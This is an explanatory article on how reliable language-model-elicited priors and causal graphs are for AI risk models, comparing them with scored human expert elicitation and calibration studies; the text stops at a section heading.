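# How reliable are priors and causal graphs obtained from language models for safety-relevant models?

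## What is asked of the language model, and where its answers go

A risk model for an AI system connects a hazard, such as a chatbot that can write working malware, to a measurable harm, such as money lost. Building one requires probabilities and a structure that specifies which events influence which others. Nobody has data for many of these probabilities. Risk analysts in nuclear power and elsewhere have long filled such gaps by questioning human experts under strict protocols. Some now put the same questions to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from vast amounts of text. How far an analyst can rely on an answer depends on what the analyst asked for and where the answer is used in the risk model.

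### Priors, networks and a ransomware example

A prior is a probability distribution that represents what someone believes about a quantity before using the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the quantity. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, which represents the belief after using the data. An elicited prior is one that an analyst gets by asking a person or a language model instead of computing it from data.

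A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows from direct causes to effects, with no cycles. A variable's parents are the variables whose arrows point to it. A Bayesian network is also a graph without cycles, and each of its variables has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of the variable's states for every combination of its parents' states. A variable without parents has only a prior. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend Bayesian networks for AI-enabled cyberattacks, largely because analysts can use them to combine scarce data with expert judgement and can update the whole network when new evidence arrives.

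One example is a model of ransomware attacks, in which criminals break into a company's network, encrypt its files and demand money for the key. Its four variables are attacker capability (low or high), intrusion, encryption and payment. Arrows run from capability to intrusion, from both capability and intrusion to encryption, and from encryption to payment. The model estimates how yearly losses change once a new AI system becomes available to attackers. All the numbers below are invented.

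| Entry | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year against the companies covered | 1,000 | Data: incident reports, network logs |
| Share of attempts by high-capability attackers, before release | 0.2 | Data, roughly |
| The same share after release | 0.4 | Elicited |
| Probability of intrusion, low / high capability | 0.02 / 0.10 | Data on known groups |
| Probability of encryption after intrusion, low / high | 0.3 / 0.6 | Partly data, partly elicited |
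| Probability of payment after encryption | 0.25 | Data: insurers' records |
| Average payment | $500,000 | Data: insurers' records |

Encryption has two parents, so its table has four rows; two of them hold zero, because nobody can encrypt files on a network they have not entered. (With ten yes-or-no parents the table would have 1,024 rows, which is one reason modellers keep these networks small.)

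An attempt by a low-capability attacker ends in encryption with probability 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, and one by a high-capability attacker with probability 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06. If *s* is the share of attempts that come from high-capability attackers, expected yearly loss is 1,000 × 0.25 × $500,000 × [0.006(1 − *s*) + 0.06*s*], which simplifies to $0.75 million plus $6.75 million times *s*. The expected loss is $2.1 million before release, when *s* is 0.2, and $3.45 million after release, using the elicited value of 0.4. The estimated effect of the AI system is therefore $1.35 million a year, which depends entirely on the language model's answer to one question and would have been half as large if that answer had been 0.3.

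The split between the rows follows a pattern in real work. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, compute risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that the chain of events completes, times the harm. They rely on historical rates and case studies to estimate risk without AI assistance, and on elicitation to estimate the uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's success or activity caused by access to an AI system.

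### Why anyone elicits

Uplift data are missing, and time alone won't fix this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether an attack involved AI. As AI spreads through ordinary crime, attacks made without it become harder to find, so the baseline also becomes less clear. Benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI systems, can show that a capability exists but not how often people will use it or with what result.

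Human experts can fill the gap, but it takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues ask for each parameter at about five levels of AI capability, and experts answer each question with four numbers: a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. For a scenario with twelve such parameters, each expert must answer about 60 questions and give 240 numbers, before any discussion. People who know both the risk domain and current AI are rare, and the systems change while the panel is still meeting. A language model can answer the questions in minutes, and an analyst can repeat the exercise for the next release. Participants in the workshop wanted this option tested, though some were uneasy because it is new and unproven. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the method is circular, because the model that supplies the estimate belongs to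 the same family of systems whose danger is being estimated.

### Four different requests

"Asking a language model for a prior" covers several tasks that have little in common beyond the keyboard.

The simplest request is for a point probability. The analyst describes a situation and asks for one number, such as the 0.4 above. Murray and colleagues tie their questions to a benchmark. They ask how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI is to develop a particular type of malware if a given benchmark task is the hardest one the AI can solve. The answer fills one cell of a table, with no indication of how much confidence to place in it.

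A full distribution gives that indication. For a proportion, analysts often use a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose two parameters act like counts of past successes and failures. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a language model turned verbal descriptions of a coin into Beta distributions. It gave Beta(1, 1), which is flat, for a coin about which nothing was known, Beta(5, 5) for one believed fair, and a curve with a sharp peak at 0.944 for one "strongly biased towards heads".

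The sharpness of a prior matters as much as its centre. Suppose the reply about high-capability attackers is Beta(4, 6), which has mean 0.4 and the weight of ten imagined observations. Investigators then trace 20 attempts picked at random and find high-capability attackers behind five. The posterior is Beta(9, 21), with mean 0.30, and the expected loss falls to $2.78 million. Had the reply been Beta(40, 60), also with mean 0.4, the same 20 cases would have moved the mean only to 0.375 and the loss to $3.28 million. Overconfidence in the prior doesn't change the first estimate, but it makes later estimates respond too little to evidence.

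Language models have also been asked for priors on regression coefficients, which are the weights in a weighted sum of features that predicts an outcome. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) asked them for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient in several models, including one that predicts urinary tract infections from home sensors in people with dementia. It put each request in 100 different wordings and merged the replies into a mixture of 100 bell curves. In the ransomware case, a coefficient could be the weight on "the company has tested its backups" in a formula that predicts payment. Most people could guess that this weight is negative, but its size is harder to intuit than a frequency, because it depends on how the analyst has scaled the feature and nobody ever observes a coefficient directly.

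The analyst also asks the language model whether each arrow belongs in the graph, meaning whether one variable directly causes another, and if so in which direction. Four variables make six pairs to ask about. Each answer is a category, so it can't be slightly off the way a number can, and leaving an arrow out is itself a substantive claim. Suppose the language model answers that capability does not affect encryption once the attacker is inside. The analyst would then use a single encryption probability for all intrusions, which past cases would put at 0.47. The analyst's model would still give a loss of $2.1 million before release, so that figure would not reveal the error, but it would give $3.03 million after release instead of $3.45 million.

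### The prior a model states and the prior its behaviour implies

All four requests yield a stated prior, which is the prior the language model gives when asked. Researchers also refer to a language model's implicit prior, meaning the distribution that would best explain its answers on other tasks if it were reasoning by Bayes' rule. The two can differ. In *LLM-Prior*, the stated prior for an unknown coin was a flat Beta(1, 1), while in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), every model tested was initially biased towards heads. These were separate experiments, so the contrast is only suggestive.

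The best-known method for eliciting an implicit prior comes from *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), which borrowed it from experiments on people. Zhu and Griffiths gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a man's current age, such as 40, and asked what age he would reach. If it answered 78, they drew a new age at random between 1 and 78, put it into the same question, and repeated the process. They ran 100 such chains of 12 rounds each. The method assumes that each answer *h* is a random draw from the posterior, which is proportional to *p*(*d*|*h*)*p*(*h*), where *d* is the age in the question. The next age is a draw from the likelihood *p*(*d*|*h*). Alternating these draws is a form of Gibbs sampling, so in the long run the answers follow the prior *p*(*h*) wherever the chain began, and the histogram of final answers estimates that prior.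 For lifespans, film runtimes and four other everyday quantities, the histogram's peak matched the one that earlier studies had found in people. For coins, the histogram was U-shaped, which would correspond to a prior under which nearly every coin lands always heads or always tails.

In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) explained how that last result, a U-shape for coins, could arise without a prior. A model might simply repeat the proportion it sees, so that 7 heads in 10 becomes 70 in 100. Chance in the simulated flips then makes the chain wander until it reaches 0 or 10 heads, where it stays because a model that has seen only one side predicts only that side. Cui and Yu proposed starting chains from different values, since a genuine prior should emerge from all of them. GPT-4o-mini failed this test on coins, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku passed,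 with a hump around one half instead of a U. Every model passed on lifespans. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4 itself, so its coin prior remains an open question, but the lifespan result looks sounder.

A newer method estimates the prior from the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer, without running chains. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small open models random strings of letters and asked how many places a cipher had shifted the alphabet. The strings gave no evidence for one answer over another, yet each model favoured some. Without such evidence, the estimated prior is essentially the average of the model's log-probabilities, pulled slightly towards uniform. The narrow error bars apply to that average and are not evidence that the network contains anything like a prior. Cheng,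 Griffiths and Snell explicitly describe their estimate as a summary of behaviour.

The practical worry for a risk model is that the numbers a language model states may be unrelated to how it otherwise behaves. Capstick and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo make predictions directly, worked out which coefficients those predictions implied, and compared them with the coefficients it had stated. The difference ranged from 0.15 to 0.39 across five medical datasets, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum difference). The implied coefficients clustered near zero, and they suspect that the model had relevant knowledge but failed to use it when predicting.

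The gap has narrowed since GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now a very old model. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that in diagnostic tasks, models' decisions still carried some information about the patient that their stated probabilities left out, though little for the strongest models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, including kidney disease screening, and inferred a single degree of belief per case from the replies. One stated probability captured over 90% of that inferred belief's power to predict the other replies for the best models, but much less for weak ones. In two models of different capability, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from which line of reasoning the model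 generated first, so a single reply is better treated as one sample than as the model's fixed estimate.

None of this shows whether a language model's estimates are accurate. A model can output 0.4 and produce answers consistent with that figure in every other task, even when the figure is wrong by half.

### Where the answers go

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A risk model's output can be evidence for a claim in that argument, such as the claim that releasing an AI system adds no more than $1 million a year to ransomware losses.

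Automated decision support is software that turns estimates into a recommendation or an action, such as holding back a release when projected losses exceed a limit. The software takes the elicited number as an input, and a person may never look at it again.

Under the $1 million limit, the system can be released only if the elicited share in the ransomware model is below about 0.35, so the language model's answer of 0.4 rules out release. After the 20 traced attempts, the analyst who started from Beta(4, 6) would release the system, but the one who started from Beta(40, 60) would not. If the arrow from capability to encryption is removed from the causal graph, the system can be released even with a share of 0.4, because the projected increase is then $0.93 million.

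## How human experts are elicited, scored and combined

In structured expert elicitation, risk analysts follow strict protocols for obtaining, checking and combining human experts' probability judgements. Psychologists have found that people misjudge probabilities in fairly predictable ways, and analysts designed many of the rules to counter these errors.

### Anchoring and overconfidence

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number seen earlier. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) showed subjects a wheel of fortune that looked random but was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among people who had seen 65, a difference equal to 36% of the 55-point gap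 between the two numbers on the wheel.

Anchoring's effect on estimates replicates well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) asked 36 groups of participants four anchoring questions, including one about the population of Chicago, and found strong effects on all four. Anchors have a less certain effect on what people will pay or accept. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated a well-known experiment on the price of listening to an unpleasant noise and got a much weaker result than the original. The effect on estimates matters more here because risk panels make estimates. Experts are also susceptible to anchoring. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents inspect a house and gave them papers that differed only in the asking price. Agents who saw higher prices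 generally gave higher valuations, though few named the asking price as a main consideration.

In a risk panel, the anchor could be last year's estimate, the first figure a senior colleague says aloud, or the expert's own best guess. An expert who starts from a best guess of 0.4 and works outwards to a low and a high value tends to stop too soon, which makes the interval too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman offered this as an explanation of overconfidence, which here means stating intervals that contain the truth less often than claimed.

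### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

The Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation, combines experts' estimates without requiring them to meet. A coordinator sends each expert a questionnaire, collects the answers, and returns an anonymous summary that includes the reasons people gave. The experts may then revise their answers, and after a few rounds the coordinator usually reports the median. Anonymity is meant to stop experts from deferring to senior colleagues. But because they see the summary before estimating again, it is hard to tell whether answers converge because experts learned from each other's reasons or because they anchored on the numbers they were shown.

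The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, brings the experts together. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes how a facilitator first trains them on a practice question, then has them declare their interests and list the evidence they are using. This alerts the facilitator to possible biases and reminds the experts of what they know beyond what first comes to mind. Each expert then individually estimates a minimum and maximum, then a median, then the quartiles. Starting with the extremes should reduce both anchoring and overconfidence, because the expert has not yet given a central guess to anchor on.

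The facilitator fits a curve to each set of answers, shows the curves to everyone and leads a discussion towards a single distribution. If the experts can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so that nobody has to give up a personal position. The facilitator then explains what the agreed curve implies, and the group corrects the curve. A forceful member can still sway the outcome, which also depends heavily on the facilitator.

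*A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each expert first answers privately with the same four numbers that Murray and colleagues use: a best guess, the two ends of a range, and a stated confidence in that range. The experts then see one another's answers without names and discuss the evidence and the wording of the question. They answer again in private, and the analyst rescales the new ranges to a common confidence level and averages the answers. Nobody has to reach a consensus, which removes one source of group pressure. The stated confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, 2010) found that experts did better when they named their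 own confidence level than when they had to fit a range to a fixed one.

### Cooke's Classical Model

Following any of these protocols does not tell an analyst whether the experts are any good. The Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft in the late 1980s, tests them by adding seed questions to the questions of interest. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, and the experts do not. For a ransomware panel, a seed question could be what share of last quarter's victims paid, according to an insurer's unpublished report. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rate predictions in the experts' own field as the best seed questions and questions about the past in a neighbouring field as a last resort.

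For each question the expert gives three quantiles: the values that the truth has, in the expert's view, a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These cut the range of possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true values should fall into the intervals in the long-run shares *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let *s* be the shares actually observed over *N* seed questions. The calibration score, as Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, defines it, is the p-value of the statistic

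2*N* · *I*(*s*, *p*), where *I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), summed over the four intervals.

The p-value is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss by at least this much. It comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which the statistic approximately follows.

Suppose that an expert answers ten seed questions, with this result:

| Where the true value fell | Expected share *p* | Observed share *s* | *s* ln(*s*/*p*) |
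|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 0.45 | 0.3 | −0.122 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 0.45 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.277 |

The last column sums to 0.531, so the statistic is 20 × 0.531, or about 10.6, and the p-value is about 0.014. Half the true values fell outside intervals that should have contained 90% of them, and a calibrated expert would do this badly in about one test in seventy. A second expert with observed shares of (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) gets a statistic of 0.89 and a score of 0.83.

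Cooke adds an information score because uselessly wide intervals can still earn a fairly good calibration score. An expert who gives such intervals, with half the true values on each side of the median, scores 0.55 for calibration on ten questions. To measure information, the analyst takes the smallest range for each question that covers every expert's quantiles and the true value, and typically extends it by 10% at both ends. The expert's information on that question is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the fraction of the range that each interval takes up, and the information score is the average over all questions. On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 40 and 50 score 1.15, while 35, 40 and 45 score 1.76.

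An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst rescales the weights to add up to one and takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions. If the first expert above has an information score of 1.76 and the second 1.15, the weights before any cut-off are 2.5% and 97.5%. Calibration dominates by design, so that experts can't make up for poorly calibrated intervals by narrowing them. The cut-off gives experts a reason to state what they really believe, since no other answers have a higher expected score in the long run. Analysts often choose the cut-off that maximises the combined distribution's score. According to *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022), this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

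Averaging experts' probabilities can give a very different result from averaging the endpoints of their intervals. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of two experts whose 90% intervals run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives an interval from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's even though both consider it very unlikely to contain the true value. Averaging the probabilities spreads the result over both intervals.

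The way experts' answers are combined also affects the best guess. When 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, the average of their medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to the true number, 200. Across 570 such predictions, the errors of the averaged medians were typically 1.46 times as large as those of the median of an equally weighted combined distribution, and 1.65 times as large as those of the median of a performance-weighted one. Neither combined distribution can be computed if the experts give only best guesses.

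### The record

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 Classical Model studies done since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields, from volcanoes to air traffic control. If all the experts were calibrated, about 500 would have a calibration score above 0.05, but only 140 did, according to the study's supplement, *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*.

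The test is also lenient. On ten questions, an expert passes with a score of 0.10 when only six of their 90% intervals contain the true value, if two of the other true values fall below the intervals and two fall above. Experts' most common fault is overconfidence. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, plotted where the true value fell in each of 6,761 expert distributions from these studies, and the values cluster at the two extremes. They give full results for one panel of 20 experts on ice sheets, and counting from their table shows that at most 60% of the panel's 90% intervals contained the true value.

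But experts do differ: the best and worst in a study usually have calibration scores at least four orders of magnitude apart, and most studies have one or two experts who pass. Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck could explain such gaps by shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times per study. If luck explained them, the real panel's average calibration should have been better than that of 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but this happened in 20. They still expect that the experts were in effect interchangeable in about a fifth of the studies.

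Reputation is a poor guide to which experts perform well. Aspinall (2013), in *Expert Elicitation*, had a panel of reservoir engineers weight one another and answer seed questions, and found big discrepancies between the ranking by peers and the ranking by answers.

### The dispute over performance weights

Critics of the Classical Model mostly accept that some experts are better than others, but they doubt that ten or so seed questions can identify the better ones well enough to beat a plain average.

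Performance weighting clearly outperforms equal weighting on the questions used to set the weights (seed questions). In the 58 studies that Cooke had assembled by 2022, it beat equal weighting on the combined score (calibration times information) in 53, and on calibration alone in 45. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) objected that this does not test prediction, because the weights depend on the same answers. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest, and scored the combination on the missing question. According to Williams and colleagues, the performance-weighted distributions were more informative than the equally weighted ones but less well calibrated. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight when the combination is scored on that question.

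In later tests, the analyst holds back a fifth of the questions instead. With ten seed questions, the analyst sets the weights using eight and scores the result on the other two, repeating this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of this happening by chance would be about two in ten million. But the average calibration score on the held-back questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5.

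Clemen's pattern therefore still holds. The calibration advantage disappears on new questions, and the remaining advantage comes from narrower distributions. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade because both figures are close to 0.5. It is less clearly a good trade for a safety case, where the most important outcomes are in the tails. A test on two questions is also too coarse to show how much calibration is lost.

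The choice of seed questions matters a great deal for any single panel. In the ice-sheet study, eight experts received weight on at least one of the 560 possible training sets, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one depending on which questions the set included. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation therefore supports the method but not a particular set of weights.

Bolger and Rowe (2015), whose critique Williams and colleagues cite, calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke agrees that ten questions reveal only large differences, but replies that panels usually contain such differences. The choice of test seems to matter less. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, note that the chi-square approximation is not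 very accurate with so few questions, but they tried four other measures of accuracy and three of them also favoured performance weights.

Comparisons with group discussion are rarer. Williams and colleagues compared SHELF, the Classical Model and equal weighting on the same questions while planning a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. The comparison used a single panel, so it is weak evidence about how the methods perform in general.

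### Seed questions that share a cause

The calibration score treats each seed question as independent evidence. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows what happens to the score when the questions are related. One published study of political violence had 21 seed questions, eight of which were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each for a different region of the world. If 2016 was an unusual year everywhere, an expert could miss all eight for that one reason, and the score would count eight separate failures.

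Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts and counted how many scored below 0.05. The share should have been 5%, but with strongly dependent seed questions it was 14% for ten questions, 25% for twenty and 68% for 100. The panels in these collections answered far fewer than 100 seed questions.

Analysts can correct for dependence by dividing the statistic by an estimate of the design effect, which is the factor by which dependence inflates the statistic on average. With a design effect of 1.5, the ten questions in the worked example are equivalent to fewer than seven independent ones. The statistic falls from 10.6 to 7.1 and the score rises from 0.014 to 0.07, so the same expert now passes. In three published studies with 18 to 21 seed questions each, Calleo's main estimates of the effective number of independent questions were only 11 to 13.

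This correction improves the experts' scores, but most remain low. In 45 published studies that partly overlap with Cooke's 49, 75% of 453 experts scored below 0.05. If every study had a design effect of 1.5, the share would be 61%, and with a design effect of 2 it would be 53%. In the political violence study, 15 experts answered every seed question. Originally they all scored below 0.001, and after the correction only one came near 0.05.

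The consequences for weighting experts are less clear. In Calleo's simulations, combined forecasts based on the corrected scores were no better than those based on the uncorrected ones, and often slightly worse, because the uncorrected method scored every expert too low but still scored the weakest experts lowest. The correction does make the p-value accurate, which matters to anyone using 0.05 as a pass mark. Dependence between seed questions is a bigger problem for the cross-validation results. If all the seed questions share one surprise, a random split puts it in both halves, and the experts who happened to be right about it look good in both. Calleo recommends keeping related questions on the same side of the split.

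No statistical method can fully solve the problem from a single panel's answers, because when every true value is higher than an expert estimated, the data look the same whether the expert was biased or the year was unusual. Calleo's estimates also depend on how far the analyst assumes the dependence extends. For the political violence study, the effective number of seeds ranges from 8 to 15 across reasonable assumptions.

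### The standard for any estimator

This scoring does not require a human expert. Cooke allows for "a human assessor, a computer code, or some combination of the two". Rongen and colleagues cite a study that scored and combined COVID-19 forecasting models this way, and researchers have since applied Classical Model weights to language models. Human and machine estimators should therefore both state distributions and have been scored on seed questions whose answers they could not look up or remember. For a language model, this excludes most published facts, so the questions should come from predictions and unpublished data.

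The seed questions should also take the same form as the real questions. Hanea and Nane warn that skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. A good calibration score is therefore weak evidence that the same source can identify which arrows belong in a causal graph.

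Language models can answer thousands of seed questions at little cost, but this removes the main limit on human panels only if the questions are independent. If every pair of questions has a modest correlation of 0.25, then under Calleo's formula the effective number of questions never exceeds about 15, however many the analyst adds.

Scores from tests of different lengths aren't comparable either. The second expert in the worked example, whose 90% intervals contained the true value 80% of the time, scored 0.83 on ten questions. A language model with the same shares over 200 independent questions would score 0.0005. Cooke's rule is to compute both scores with the smaller *N*.

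About three in four experts fail the test, so a language model that does as well as a typical expert meets only a low standard. An equally weighted panel is harder to match. It needs no seed questions to set its weights, and it was slightly better calibrated on held-back questions than the performance-weighted panels.

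## Tests of stated distributions against known quantities

Researchers can compute unpublished statistics from large databases and use them for seed questions whose answers a language model is unlikely to have memorized.

### Priors worth about five samples

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses 178 statistics computed from Glassdoor's job postings, PitchBook's records of company funding, and NHANES, a US health survey. For most of the statistics, a program picked one to three conditions at random and averaged some quantity over the rows that met them. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. The program discarded small groups. It also discarded groups whose average was close to that of the whole database, because a model could answer those with a well-known overall figure.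 These steps make it less likely that a model has memorized the answers but don't rule it out, since 19 of the statistics have no conditions.

Each model selected a normal, lognormal or Beta distribution, and its parameters, as a prior for the true average. Renda and colleagues compared this prior with an estimate from five randomly chosen rows of the same group. Their error ratio divides the average distance between the prior's mean and the true average by the same measure for the five-row estimates. A ratio below one means that the prior's mean was closer to the true average, on average, than the five-row estimates were.

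The error ratio ignores how wide the prior is, so they also used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the probability that the prior gives to values up to *x*, *y* is the true value, and the bracketed term is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a prior puts all its probability on one value, its score is the distance between that value and the true value. Spreading the probability out lowers the score when that value is wrong, but raises it above zero when the value is right.

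For most models, the average error was at least as large as that of the five-row estimates, and for some it was much larger. The table shows the results for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025 and one of the best of the six tested.

| Database | CRPS relative to five rows | Prior closer to truth than 5 rows | Prior closer than 30 rows | Prior plus 5 rows closer than 5 rows alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
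| Glassdoor | 2.42 | 37% | 9% | 71% |
| PitchBook | 1.01 | 51% | 51% | 70% |
| NHANES | 1.17 | 74% | 38% | 70% |

"About five samples" is therefore a rough average. By the share of wins, o4-mini's priors were worth fewer than five rows for jobs and between ten and twenty for health. The PitchBook figure barely changes with the number of rows, probably because funding is so skewed that even thirty companies give a poor estimate of the average. In the last column, a prior too weak to use alone still usually improved an estimate from a few data points.

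In the ransomware model, suppose the language model's answer of 0.4 for the share of high-capability attackers contains as much information as five traced attempts. Its standard error would then be about 0.22, or $1.5 million a year, which is more than the estimated effect of $1.35 million. A prior with this much uncertainty would be roughly Beta(2, 3).

The stated priors were often too narrow. Under a normal distribution, 80% of true values should fall within about 1.3 standard deviations of the mean, but even for the best models, it took two to three standard deviations to cover 80%. Wider priors had larger errors on the health questions but not reliably in the other two domains, so a narrow prior did not dependably indicate accuracy. Asking for quantiles instead of parameters, changing the system prompt, or changing the amount of reasoning made no important difference.

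### Intervals that usually miss

In April 2026, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues tested the intervals that language models state, in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions about personality traits, Americans' health, health statistics by country, and jobs and pay. For each question, they requested a best guess and a 95% interval.

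Depending on the model and its settings, the intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.6% and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 9.5%. Opus 4.5's best guesses were reasonably accurate, with a median error of about 23%, but its intervals were far too narrow for errors of that size.

Suppose that a model about as good as the best of these answers 20 seed questions, and nine true values fall inside its 95% intervals. With two bins, inside and outside, the expected shares are 0.95 and 0.05 and the observed shares are 0.45 and 0.55. The Classical Model's statistic is then

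2 × 20 × [0.45 ln(0.45/0.95) + 0.55 ln(0.55/0.05)] ≈ 39.

Anything above 3.8 fails at the 0.05 level. A calibrated source would do this badly about four times in ten billion tests.

Part of the shortfall may come from the wording of the questions. One sample question asks what percentage of people from Germany are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" and requests a "95% confidence interval". In statistics, a confidence interval usually describes sampling error, which is tiny in a large survey. A model could reasonably have given the margin a survey would report, which leaves out the model's own uncertainty about the survey's result. The question also doesn't define "extremely high". A SHELF facilitator would have settled both points before anyone gave a number.

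Other interval tests found better coverage, though still too low. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on order-of-magnitude puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Intervals stated at 99% contained the answer about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was almost the same for 90% intervals (63%) as for 99% intervals (64%). Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if the tails of its own distribution were cut off. If so, asking a model for a more extreme percentile will not produce a usable worst case.

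The best results come from *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), which asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numbers reported in the news between September 2025 and January 2026. With access to an archive of articles, Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the correct number 79.1% of the time, Grok 4's 76.4% and GPT-5.4's 75.3%. Some questions were easy, such as one asking how much yearly climate finance rich countries had pledged by 2035, a figure they had agreed in November 2024. Coverage was lower for larger numbers, falling below 65% for most models when the answer exceeded 100,000.

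The next table shows the same two-bin test applied to these results and to the human panel on ice sheets, with each coverage figure rounded to a whole number of hits out of 20.

| Source | Stated level | Coverage | Hits in 20 | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 44% | 9 | 39 | 0.0000000004 |
| Average in Epstein and colleagues | 99% | 65% | 13 | 39 | 0.0000000005 |
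| Ice-sheet experts | 90% | at most 60% | 12 | 12 | 0.0004 |
| Best model in Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 79% | 16 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

The ice-sheet experts also fail, but by much less than the models in the first two rows. Gemini 3.1 Pro would pass on 20 questions, but only because that is too few to detect an 11-point shortfall; on all 1,000 its statistic is about 104. The comparison is loose because the models answered questions about news items, which are easier than the experts' questions about the future of an ice sheet.

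### Errors in the best guess

Widening an interval does not correct a best guess that is biased in a consistent direction. On the questions about percentages in NHANES, the median answer in Hobor and colleagues' study was 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%. They call this anchoring, although nobody had shown the models a number, so "a pull towards low values" describes it better. They also compared the models with a rule that always answers 50%. The models were closer to the truth on 89% of personality questions but on only 61% of the NHANES ones. For conditions affecting more than half of people, the figure was 58%. (For rare conditions it was 97.5%, but any low guess beats 50% there.)

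A risk model with this bias would understate common harms. But an analyst can't correct for it by raising every estimate, because Renda and colleagues found the opposite bias. For every model they tested, too many true values fell in the lowest quarter of the stated distribution, which means the estimates tended to be too high. The difference may arise because many of their health questions asked for averages, such as average body weight, instead of percentages.

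### More reasoning and web search

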